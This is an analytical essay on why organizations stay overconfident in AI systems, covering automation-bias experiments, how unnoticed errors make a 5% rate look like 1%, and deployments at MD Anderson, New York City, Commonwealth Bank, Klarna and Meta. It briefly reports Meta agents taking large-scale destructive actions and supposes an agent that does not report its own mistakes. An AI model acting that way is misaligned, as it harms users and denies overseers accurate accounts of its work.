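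Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Still, METR's two trials pointed in opposite directions within a year, so a forecast based on how much time AI saved in early 2025 would already be out of date.

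Most of the remaining work on the agent is ordinary IT, such as cleaning up a customer database and connecting a payment system, rather than AI. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in the size of overruns over the 13 years they studied, although the technology changed a great deal. It makes sense to split the budget and use the IT projects as the reference class only for the ordinary work.

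Suppose the manager's estimate includes $300,000 for getting the model to behave well and $700,000 for everything else. If a better model halves the first part and the second overruns by the average ratio of 1.8, the project will cost $150,000 + 1.8 × $700,000, or $1.41 million. If AI coding tools also cut the cost of the ordinary work by a third, the total falls to $990,000, and the manager's forecast is about right. The accuracy of the $1 million forecast therefore depends less on how well the agent handles refunds, which the board saw, than on how much AI speeds up the company's programmers, which METR is still trying to measure.

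## Why overconfidence survives after rollout

Suppose the customer-support agent goes live, with employees checking its answers. It handles 10,000 requests a month, so the company soon has far more evidence than any demonstration could provide. The directors would know the agent's true success rate within days if someone recorded every failed request, but the agent does not report its own mistakes, and people miss many of them.

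### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on wrong advice. For example, an employee might approve a refund that an AI agent miscalculated. They make an omission error when they miss something the aid did not flag, such as a fraudulent claim that an employee overlooks because the agent raised no alert.

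Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both errors in a simulated flight task. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick and pressed buttons when their gauges or map called for it. Half also had a computer that prompted them. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the computer was not. Of 100 events, the computer gave no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for another six.

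Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Those with the computer also followed about 65% of its wrong prompts, even though the gauges contradicted them.

In Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, students with the computer handled more of the 100 events correctly overall than students without it (88.7 against 83.7), so it was worth having. They also underestimated it, believing it flagged 81% of events when it flagged 94%. Automation bias is therefore different from overconfidence, since these students relied on the computer too much without thinking too highly of it. But people who don't check an aid can't find out how often it is wrong, so any overconfidence they started with will last.

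Professionals make the same errors. Aviation Today describes a simulator study in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though they later said on a questionnaire that this warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a related study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A company that asks its reviewers whether they checked an answer could get sincere but wrong replies.

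One experiment with radiologists resembles a demonstration followed by a rollout. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors.

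### Wrong advice from language models

Training in how to use AI does not make physicians immune to its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

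Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing correct help on three cases rather than from being misled.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered each dermatology question alone before seeing the AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy then rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study was not randomized.

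When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and trickier questions may have produced both convincing citations and less certain physicians. Still, these physicians looked at the evidence, and some then changed a correct answer. A hospital that measured only average accuracy would see a gain of 12 points and have little reason to look for the 23 reversals.

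*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three randomized experiments in which 1,372 participants solved logic puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some worked without AI, but most could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people working alone got about 46% right. With the chatbot available, they got 71% right when its advice was correct and 31% when it was wrong, according to Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them.

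When participants earned 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right, they rejected 42% of the wrong advice instead of 20%. The experiment introduced the payment and the feedback together, so it is unclear which mattered more. An employee approving refunds usually gets neither immediate feedback nor a payment for each correct decision.

People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong advice. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the employees most eager to use AI may be the least likely to question it. They are also the most likely to volunteer to review it.

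AI errors did much less harm in a randomized trial with pathologists. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI prediction in only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations. But the AI was wrong 120 times, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched its error in 93 of those cases. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI.

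Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that calling such errors "over-reliance" can hide their other causes. The AI did not cause those 81 errors. But the cause makes no difference to an organization trying to learn how often its AI is wrong, because when a pathologist and an AI make the same mistake, their opinions match in the record.

### How a 5% error rate looks like 1%

The error rate that an organization sees depends on how many errors its people notice:

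apparent error rate = true error rate × share of errors noticed

Suppose that by launch the vendor has reduced the customer-support agent's failure rate to 5%, and that the employees checking its answers notice 20% of the failures. Out of 10,000 requests, the agent gets 500 wrong. The employees report 100 of these and the other 400 count as successes, so the monthly report shows an error rate of 1%.

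The directors now believe the agent succeeds 99% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. If they require 98% before letting it issue large refunds, it will appear to meet that requirement when it doesn't.

A detection rate of 20% is low but plausible. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one addressed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

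The apparent error rate can also move in the wrong direction.

| Situation | True error rate | Share noticed | Apparent error rate | Unnoticed errors per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 5% | 20% | 1% | 400 |
| Reviewers check less | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 450 |
| Reviewers check less and the agent gets worse | 8% | 10% | 0.8% | 720 |
| A better agent with careful reviewers | 2% | 50% | 1% | 100 |

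If the agent's error rate rose from 5% to 8% while reviewers became half as attentive, the monthly report would show an improvement. A company with a much better agent and careful reviewers would report the same 1% that the company in the example reported at launch.

Many errors go unnoticed because they look like successes. When an AI agent refunds $20 too much, the refund looks like any other, and the customer has no reason to complain. When it refunds $20 too little, the customer may dispute the payment through the card company, which notifies finance, or leave a bad review, which goes to marketing. Each department sees a few odd cases, and the team running the agent sees none.

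Organizations also evaluate very little of what an AI system produces. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot, set up to find errors, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe to help write 7,545 notes. Even there, they evaluated only 356 of the notes, or 4.7%.

Reviewers have less reason to check carefully as errors become rarer. If a careful check takes two minutes and the agent fails 20% of requests, a reviewer who catches every error finds one about every ten minutes. At a 1% error rate, the same reviewer finds one about every three hours and 20 minutes. Qi and Wang cite a theoretical paper by Bastani and Cachon showing that more reliable AI can make it harder to give people an incentive to stay vigilant. They also cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better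 than they are, partly because their own decisions limit which outcomes they see.

### Confidence without feedback

Accurate confidence scores from an AI system could direct reviewers to the doubtful cases, but users seldom notice when the scores are wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

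Only 26% of people using the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, and 29% of people using the underconfident AI recognized that it was underconfident. Most thought the stated confidence was about right. People using the overconfident AI followed 41% of its wrong advice, compared with 28% for the accurately calibrated version. Their accuracy improved by 7 points with the overconfident AI, compared with 12 points for the calibrated one.

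These participants received no feedback on whether each answer was correct, so they had little chance of doing better. In a second experiment, the researchers gave another 126 people that feedback and told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. About three-quarters then recognized the problem. But they lost trust in the AI's answers and rejected more of its good advice, so their results were no better overall.

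People may even see benefits from a system that does nothing. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. They told participants that an AI would adjust the pace to their stress level in half of the trials, but there was no AI.

Participants estimated that they would get, or had gotten, an average of 142 out of 200 letters right with the AI on and 130 with it off. Their actual accuracy was 90.1% with it on and 89.4% with it off, a difference of one to two letters in 200. The researchers had told about half of the participants that the AI made performance worse and increased stress, but this had no clear effect on their estimates.

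The result is weaker than it first appears. Only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in the AI. When asked directly whether it had improved their performance, participants gave a neutral answer on average. In an online follow-up, people who had to show that they understood the negative description no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, but still expected to be faster. Even so, a company that judges an AI tool by asking users how much it helps could get encouraging answers when the tool is useless.

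Real improvement can also hide overconfidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used a language model to solve law school admission problems. In the first experiment, participants scored about three points above the norm but overestimated their scores by about four points.

### "A human reviews everything"

Directors who are unsure about an AI agent may approve it because a person reviews every answer. Whether this review protects anyone depends on how many errors the reviewers catch, which few companies measure.

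If each two-minute check costs $1 in wages, reviewing 10,000 answers costs $10,000. If each uncaught error still costs $54, reviewers who catch 20% of the 500 errors save $5,400, so the company loses money on the review and still sends out 400 wrong answers. The reviewers would have to catch 37% of the errors to break even (185 × $54 ≈ $10,000).

Review can also be a formality. In the study of replies to patients, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. An approval log would list even those drafts as reviewed by a physician.

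Adding a second reviewer may not help. In another flight experiment, described in Skitka's NASA report, 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked together. The pairs missed as many unflagged events as the individuals and followed wrong prompts just as often. Displaying "Verify" with each prompt made no difference either. Making people formally accountable may not be enough, since Mosier and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on pilots, although pilots who personally felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors.

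A better display can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people reading a detailed log of an AI agent's steps missed small but important errors. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

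*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that language models used to review AI-written clinical notes are especially poor at noticing missing information. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and having the model vote several times, but none made detection good enough to use.

Human review can still work very well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that having people check notes made by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors were common, and many misheard words probably looked wrong on the page. The customer-support agent's errors are rarer and look like normal refunds, so they are much harder for reviewers to catch.

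### Escalation of commitment

Even when bad news reaches the people who approved a system, they may respond by spending more on it. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students playing an executive decided how much more research money to give a company division after learning how it had performed since it was first funded. They gave the most when they had made the original choice to fund it over another division and it had then done badly.

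Suppose the company has spent $1.8 million on the agent, and fixing its remaining problems would cost $600,000 and save $400,000. The company should stop, because the fix would cost $200,000 more than it saves and the $1.8 million is gone either way. But stopping would force the project's sponsor to explain a $1.8 million loss now, instead of continuing and hoping to be proved right. The sponsor can easily defend continuing by pointing to the monthly report, which shows a 1% error rate.

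Waiting for the next AI model can be sensible, since sponsors who argue that it will fix a project's problems have often been right in recent years. But they can make the same argument every quarter, so directors could ask whether they would start the project today, at the remaining cost and with the models now available.

Staw's participants were students spending imaginary money. Some evidence comes from real organizations, including Jerry Ross and Staw's later case study of the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York, whose owner kept building as costs soared and never operated it commercially. Such case studies show that organizations can escalate their commitment to a failing project, but not how often they do.

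The evidence on automation bias and miscalibrated confidence also comes from experiments on individuals or pairs. None of them followed an organization's beliefs about an AI system over months of use, so the claim that organizations stay overconfident is an inference. People may also defer less at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help in their consultations and the notes of those who did not. This suggests that the physicians with the chatbot did not simply copy its assessments.

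### When one failure ends a useful project

Organizations can also overreact to a public error. Suppose the agent refunds $9,000 to the wrong person, who posts the confirmation online. That month, the agent's 9,500 correct answers saved $57,000. After subtracting $21,600 for the 400 unnoticed errors, $10,000 for the reviewers and the $9,000 refund, the company is still $16,400 ahead. The directors may shut the agent down anyway, much as people with algorithm aversion abandon a useful system after seeing it fail. They didn't react to the unnoticed errors, which cost more than twice as much as the refund.

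Employees can also give up on a system without telling anyone. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 report by WalkMe, which sells software that helps companies get employees to use new technology. It found that 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools in the previous month and done the work by hand. If the company's employees mainly bypass the agent on requests it handles badly, its recorded error rate will fall even though the agent has not improved.

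## Rollouts that ran ahead of the evidence

The customer-support agent is hypothetical, but real organizations have also spent money or cut jobs before they had good evidence that an AI system could do the work. The best-documented case is IBM's Watson at a cancer center in Texas. Other cases come from New York City, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Klarna and Meta.

The same five questions apply to each case:

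1. What had people seen the system do?
2. What other evidence was there?
3. What did the organization decide?
4. What happened?
5. What else could explain it?

No public record shows that a particular demonstration led to the decision in any of these cases, so the cases are better evidence that organizations commit too early than that demonstrations cause them to.

### Watson wins a quiz show

In February 2011 Watson, a computer system that answered questions asked in ordinary English, played a televised match of the American quiz show Jeopardy! against two of its greatest champions. Watson won with $77,147, and Ken Jennings came second with $24,000.

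Watson's televised match was a real contest. IBM did not choose the clues and could not film retakes, as it could have for a staged product video. Its researchers also knew that Watson had won 71% of its 55 practice games against former champions, but television viewers saw only the match that it won.

Watson's win at Jeopardy! showed that it could find facts quickly in a huge amount of text, but the win was weak evidence about medicine because finding facts is only part of an oncologist's job. Each clue had one short answer that the show's writers already knew. Watson received the clues as text and could stay silent when its confidence was low. A leukemia patient's history may be scattered across years of notes and test results, specialists may disagree about the best treatment, and the patient needs a decision even when everyone is unsure.

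Publicity for the cancer work still mentioned the quiz show. The Texas Tribune (2013) introduced Watson with its winning streak and wrote that it had "a new problem to solve: cancer." An article from Texas Medical Center (2014) credited the win to the same computing power that the cancer project would use. This would have persuaded anyone who judged Watson as they would a person.

### Four years at MD Anderson

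MD Anderson Cancer Center began working with IBM in 2012 to build the Oncology Expert Advisor. The system would read patients' records and the medical literature, then suggest treatments and clinical trials, starting with leukemia.

IBM and MD Anderson announced a public showing of a prototype in October 2013, after what MD Anderson (2013) called a year-long collaboration. The showing came too late to explain why the project began, but it could have helped the project grow. In November, MD Anderson's *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013) told patients that its doctors would "soon" use the system. Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts* reports that after 18 months the team had spent $2.5 million on consulting fees and asked the university's Board of Regents for another $14 million to add five types of leukemia. The request must have come within months of the showing, but only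 the timing connects them.

Doctors who worked with the prototype were impressed. A 2015 Washington Post story, reprinted as Daily Herald's *IBM Watson's next feat?*, describes young doctors at the leukemia center who had to summarize patients' records for senior staff each morning. Watson always seemed to have the best answers. One doctor said "He beats me," according to *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*. These doctors were experts who had seen Watson work more than once, so their opinion deserves more weight than a launch audience's. But they were praising its summaries, and good summaries do not show that its treatment recommendations were right.

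The best numerical evidence came from an internal pilot on lung cancer. Ars Technica reports that staff told the University of Texas System's auditors that the AI system's predictions were nearly 90% accurate. Nobody can judge that figure without knowing how many patients the pilot covered and what counted as a correct prediction. If "correct" meant agreeing with MD Anderson's own specialists, for example, the figure would be little help in predicting how the system would do at a hospital with different patients and drugs.

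By the end of August 2016, MD Anderson had paid outside firms more than $62 million and still had no product, according to Fierce Biotech's *Clouded by MD Anderson audit, IBM Watson unveils new partnerships*. About $39 million went to IBM. Most of the rest went to the consulting firm PwC, which was supposed to write a business plan. Ars Technica puts PwC's share at nearly $23 million and CIO at just over $21 million.

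Forbes reported in 2017 that the first IBM contract was for $2.4 million and that MD Anderson extended it 12 times. IBM's final total was about 16 times the original figure, an extreme overrun for an IT project. Comparing it with other overruns is a little unfair, because the hospital had also asked for more work.

The audit found that the project had avoided several of the usual checks. Lynda Chin, the scientist who led it, set up most of the agreements without competitive bidding and did not put the project through the IT department's approval process. Some fees were just below the level that required the regents' approval. The project also spent donations that had not arrived, which left an $11.59 million deficit.

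CIO reports that almost all the spending lacked the regents' approval, but Dinsmore writes that they approved the project's expansion to outside hospitals in February 2014. In either case, fewer people than usual had a chance to ask what the prototype had proved.

The audit concluded that in September 2016 the system was "not in clinical use" and that nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson. The IBM agreement then in force prohibited using the system to treat patients, except to test it. IBM ended its support that month, nearly three years after MD Anderson promised that its doctors would soon use the system.

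### Did Watson fail, or did the project?

IBM fairly pointed out that the auditors had examined procurement, not how well the system worked. The audit is strong evidence about the money and the lack of clinical use, but not about whether Watson's recommendations were any good.

The project may instead have stopped because the hospital changed its software. The pilots ran on MD Anderson's old medical records system, which the hospital then replaced with one made by Epic. The project team never connected Watson to the new system, a step that demonstrations rarely include. Staff told the auditors that testing could not resume until Watson was connected and the drug and clinical trial data were updated. The 90% result therefore came from conditions that no longer existed at the hospital.

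Chin denied that the system was a failure. "It is a success technically," she said in Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She thought IT policies should not govern the work because it was a research experiment, and she said the hospital's technology leaders had attended weekly meetings. Ronald DePinho, MD Anderson's chief executive and Chin's husband, told employees that the hospital had paused the project to develop a better plan for selling it.

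The hospital paid consultants more than $20 million for a business plan and told patients that their doctors would soon be using the system, which hospitals do not usually do for an experiment. If the project was still an experiment, its failure to reach patients is less damning, since many experiments fail.

Dinsmore mainly blames poor management and a lack of demand. Chin told the auditors that other hospitals had shown little interest in trying the system and that security reviews had taken too long. Both explanations could be true, since some hospitals could have been uninterested while others were stuck in reviews, though Dinsmore thinks they conflict. He also suggests that a donor's $50 million pledge made the team less worried about approvals. Escalation of commitment may have contributed to the 12 extensions, but the team could also have sincerely expected a promising tool to need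 more work.

Another hospital's experience suggests that Watson was only part of the problem. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York started a similar project with IBM at about the same time, and it produced Watson for Oncology, a commercial product that hospitals in several countries bought.

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, covers 26 studies comparing that product's recommendations with the decisions of teams of doctors. Agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83% of cases. It was generally lower for older patients, for advanced cancers and at hospitals where the recommended treatments were hard to get.

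Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure, because the doctors may be wrong. But a hospital that visited a clinic where Watson agreed with the doctors 96% of the time would have had little idea whether to expect 96% or 23% with its own doctors. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. A few years earlier, the business had employed 7,000 people and IBM had estimated the market at $200 billion, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

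### New York City's business chatbot

In September 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It was a small part of MyCity, a project to bring city services together on one website.

There is little public evidence from before the launch. When auditors recommended tougher testing, the city's technology office responded with a one-page summary of a 2023 test. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the auditors could not tell from the summary whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

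The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes a recorded panel discussion in which Rakesh Malhotra, whose company helped build the city's chatbot, said every conversation with the small business department had been about "How do we get to yes?" The department's commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had given a customer wrong information about refunds and said, "That can't happen to government."

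When The Markup and the local newsroom THE CITY tested New York City's AI chatbot in 2024, it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It also told shops they could refuse cash, although the city had banned this in 2020, and could not state the minimum wage correctly. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems and build "the best chatbot system on the globe," according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

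The city added warnings, improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to cover general city services. The city still officially called the chatbot a beta and had no plans to change that, which allowed it to run a full public service while describing it as a trial.

By late 2025 the city and its auditors disagreed about how well the chatbot worked, largely because they divided by different numbers.

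| Measure | City's figure | Auditors' figure | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% | The city used a count of recorded prompts, the auditors all questions asked |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% | 71.4% | The city divided by all prompts, the auditors by ratings received |

Neither feedback figure is a good estimate of how many users were unhappy. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but gave only 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The city's figure is accurate only if everyone who gave no rating was satisfied. The auditors' figure would apply to all users if those who left ratings were typical, but annoyed people may be more likely to leave one. From the ratings alone, the true share could be almost anything above 2%.

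In their own tests, the auditors asked about trash disposal for businesses, and the chatbot replied that it had no information. When they asked the same question again, it gave a detailed answer. Swapping a few words, or typing "nyc" instead of "NYC," could also affect whether it answered. Someone could easily have given an honest and impressive demonstration of this chatbot by asking questions in the wording that worked.

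Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it cost about half a million dollars. By February 4, almost two years after reporters published its errors, the city had taken it down. City leaders had learned of the failures quickly, but little changed until Mamdani replaced Adams.

Politics is clearly part of the explanation. Mamdani was blaming Adams for a $12 billion budget gap, of which the chatbot's cost was about 0.004%. The auditors also thought the city had managed the entire $100 million MyCity project badly, so the chatbot's problems may have had little to do with anyone's view of AI. The chatbot's failure also did not deter the city from using AI. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes the new administration's growing use of it.

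### Commonwealth Bank counts its calls

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. It was already using an AI voice bot to answer customers' phone calls, and said the bot had reduced calls to staff by 2,000 a week.

The bank's union disputed the claim, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the 45 job cuts and apologized. It admitted that its assessment had not adequately considered everything relevant to the business.

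Simple arithmetic could have raised doubts earlier. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours, or about 51 minutes per call for 2,000 calls. If a typical call takes ten minutes, including follow-up notes, 2,000 fewer calls would free up about nine people. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but the saving it cited publicly fell far short of justifying that number.

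Even if the voice bot had worked exactly as the bank said, the bank could still have misjudged staffing, because customer demand can rise for other reasons. Without a union that could contest the figures before a tribunal, the bank might have cut the jobs and covered the gap with overtime, and outsiders would probably have counted the voice bot as a success.

### Klarna's live results

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had much better evidence than a demonstration. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and would add $40 million to that year's profit. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents and contacted Klarna again about the same problem 25% less often. They resolved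 their problems in under two minutes, down from 11.

Although nobody had picked three easy requests for a board meeting, Klarna reported the figures itself, as averages, and did not publish a comparison of people and AI on the same requests. If the assistant took mostly simple questions and people got the difficult ones, equal satisfaction would not mean equal ability.

Suppose 90% of the assistant's chats are simple and 95% of those customers are happy, but only 40% of customers in the other 10% of chats are. Overall satisfaction is 89.5%, which looks excellent. Most customers with difficult problems, perhaps a stolen card or a disputed debt, would be unhappy, but there are too few of them to lower the average much.

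In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost when organizing its customer service and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Many headlines presented this as a failure of AI.

Klarna kept the assistant, though, and in November 2025 said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Its change of course was therefore more a correction than a reversal. The assistant could handle an enormous number of chats, as Klarna had expected, but the company had misjudged how many customers would still need a person. Klarna was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in September 2025. This gave it a reason to advertise its savings and later to reassure people about its service, so its public statements may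 not reflect what its managers believed.

### Meta's canceled layoffs

Meta came close to a far larger commitment in 2026. Using internal documents it had obtained, Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) that the chief executive and his top managers drew up Project OT (Organisation Transformation) in January. AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and small groups of people would supervise the agents. Executives considered scenarios that cut many teams by as much as 60%, with layoffs in May and again in November.

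On the night of May 19, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second round of layoffs. The first round went ahead the next day, when Meta laid off 10% of its employees. The company told Reuters that it had never planned to cut 60% of its whole workforce, and that the scenarios also included moving people to other jobs.

Some of the internal figures appear in a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026).

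| Measure | Change over a year |
|---|---|
| Changes to Meta's internal code | +220% |
| New or updated features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical incidents and possible data leaks | +40% |
| Staff time spent fixing such problems | +70% |

A manager watching agents write code at Meta would have seen the increase in code changes. Meta was making 3.2 times as many changes but shipping only 1.36 times as many features, so each feature took about 2.4 times as many changes as before. This may partly be because agents make smaller changes, or because some features were not finished yet.

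The 40% rise in incidents is less alarming than it looks because the number of features also rose 36%, so incidents per feature rose only about 3% (1.40 / 1.36 = 1.03). Staff time spent on repairs rose about 25% per feature, which is worse but does not suggest a collapse. These averages can hide a few very serious incidents, and the documents describe agents taking large-scale destructive actions that a person would probably not have taken.

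*Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) attributes the cancellation to agents that underdelivered. Reuters gives two other possible reasons. Employees were in open revolt, partly over software that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train agents, and some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its huge spending on AI. The public evidence does not show which of the three mattered most.

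Meta at least had figures that could have changed its plans, and it canceled the second round of layoffs six months before it was due. The correction came too late for any employees who lost their jobs in May because Meta expected agents to do their work. Public accounts do not establish how many employees that was.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Stories about cases like these often include the statistic that 95% of AI pilots fail. The statistic comes mainly from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report claimed that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and that only 5% of integrated pilots were producing millions of dollars in value.

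The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. None of these is a random sample of pilots. The sample is also small for estimating a rate as low as 5%. If the 5% figure came from the 52 interviews alone, it would represent about three organizations. Even with random sampling, the true rate could then plausibly be from 1% to 16%.

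The report counted a specialized tool as successful if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A pilot that saved each employee an hour a week could fail this test if nobody had measured the time saved. The report described its figures as directionally accurate and based on interviews rather than official company reporting.

The report's breakdown by stage suggests a very different failure rate for pilots.

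| Share of organizations that | General tools such as ChatGPT | Specialized tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Put them into use successfully | 40% | 5% |

For specialized tools, 5% of organizations succeeded but only 20% had run a pilot, so the success rate among those that tried was 5 / 20, or 25%. For general tools it was 40 / 50, or 80%. The famous 95% includes every organization that did not succeed with a specialized tool, and most of those had never piloted one. Chaney's unsourced figure for failed pilots may well be a garbled version of that 95%.

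Critics such as Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute objected to the small sample and the narrow definition of success. Others saw a conflict of interest, because the report recommended agents that learn and work together, the kind of technology NANDA develops.

The general finding that few companies could show a financial return in 2025 is still plausible, since most executives in the much larger survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity. But a company can see no effect because it barely uses AI, because the gains are too small to notice, or because its pilot failed. Of these, only a failed pilot could be the result of a misleading demonstration.

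### Three in four have rolled back an agent

Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports a global survey in which 74% of enterprises had rolled back a customer-facing AI agent. This figure measures something different from NANDA's, which was about whether AI had produced a return. A company can roll back a profitable agent because it insulted a customer.

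The 74% also counts enterprises, not agents. A large company may run many agents, and it needs to withdraw only one to be included. If every company ran ten agents and each had the same independent chance p of being rolled back, then:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.74, so p ≈ 12.6%

On those assumptions, about seven in eight agents would still be running. The share no longer running would be 24% if each company ran five agents, and 6.5% if each ran 20. The headline could therefore be accurate even if most deployments were going well.

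A rollback can also reflect good monitoring. Suppose two banks launch the same agent, and it starts giving wrong advice about overdrafts. The first bank notices within a day, withdraws the agent and relaunches a corrected version the next week, while the second never notices. Only the first would count toward the 74%, although its customers are much better off. The customer-facing failures in VentureBeat's August survey are ambiguous in the same way.

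The survey would be more useful if it reported how long the agents stayed offline and whether the company had already laid off the people who could take over. Switching an agent off for an afternoon is routine maintenance unless no employees are left to answer the calls, in which case it is a crisis. The figure also deserves less weight if the organization that paid for the survey sells a remedy.

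### What failure cases leave out

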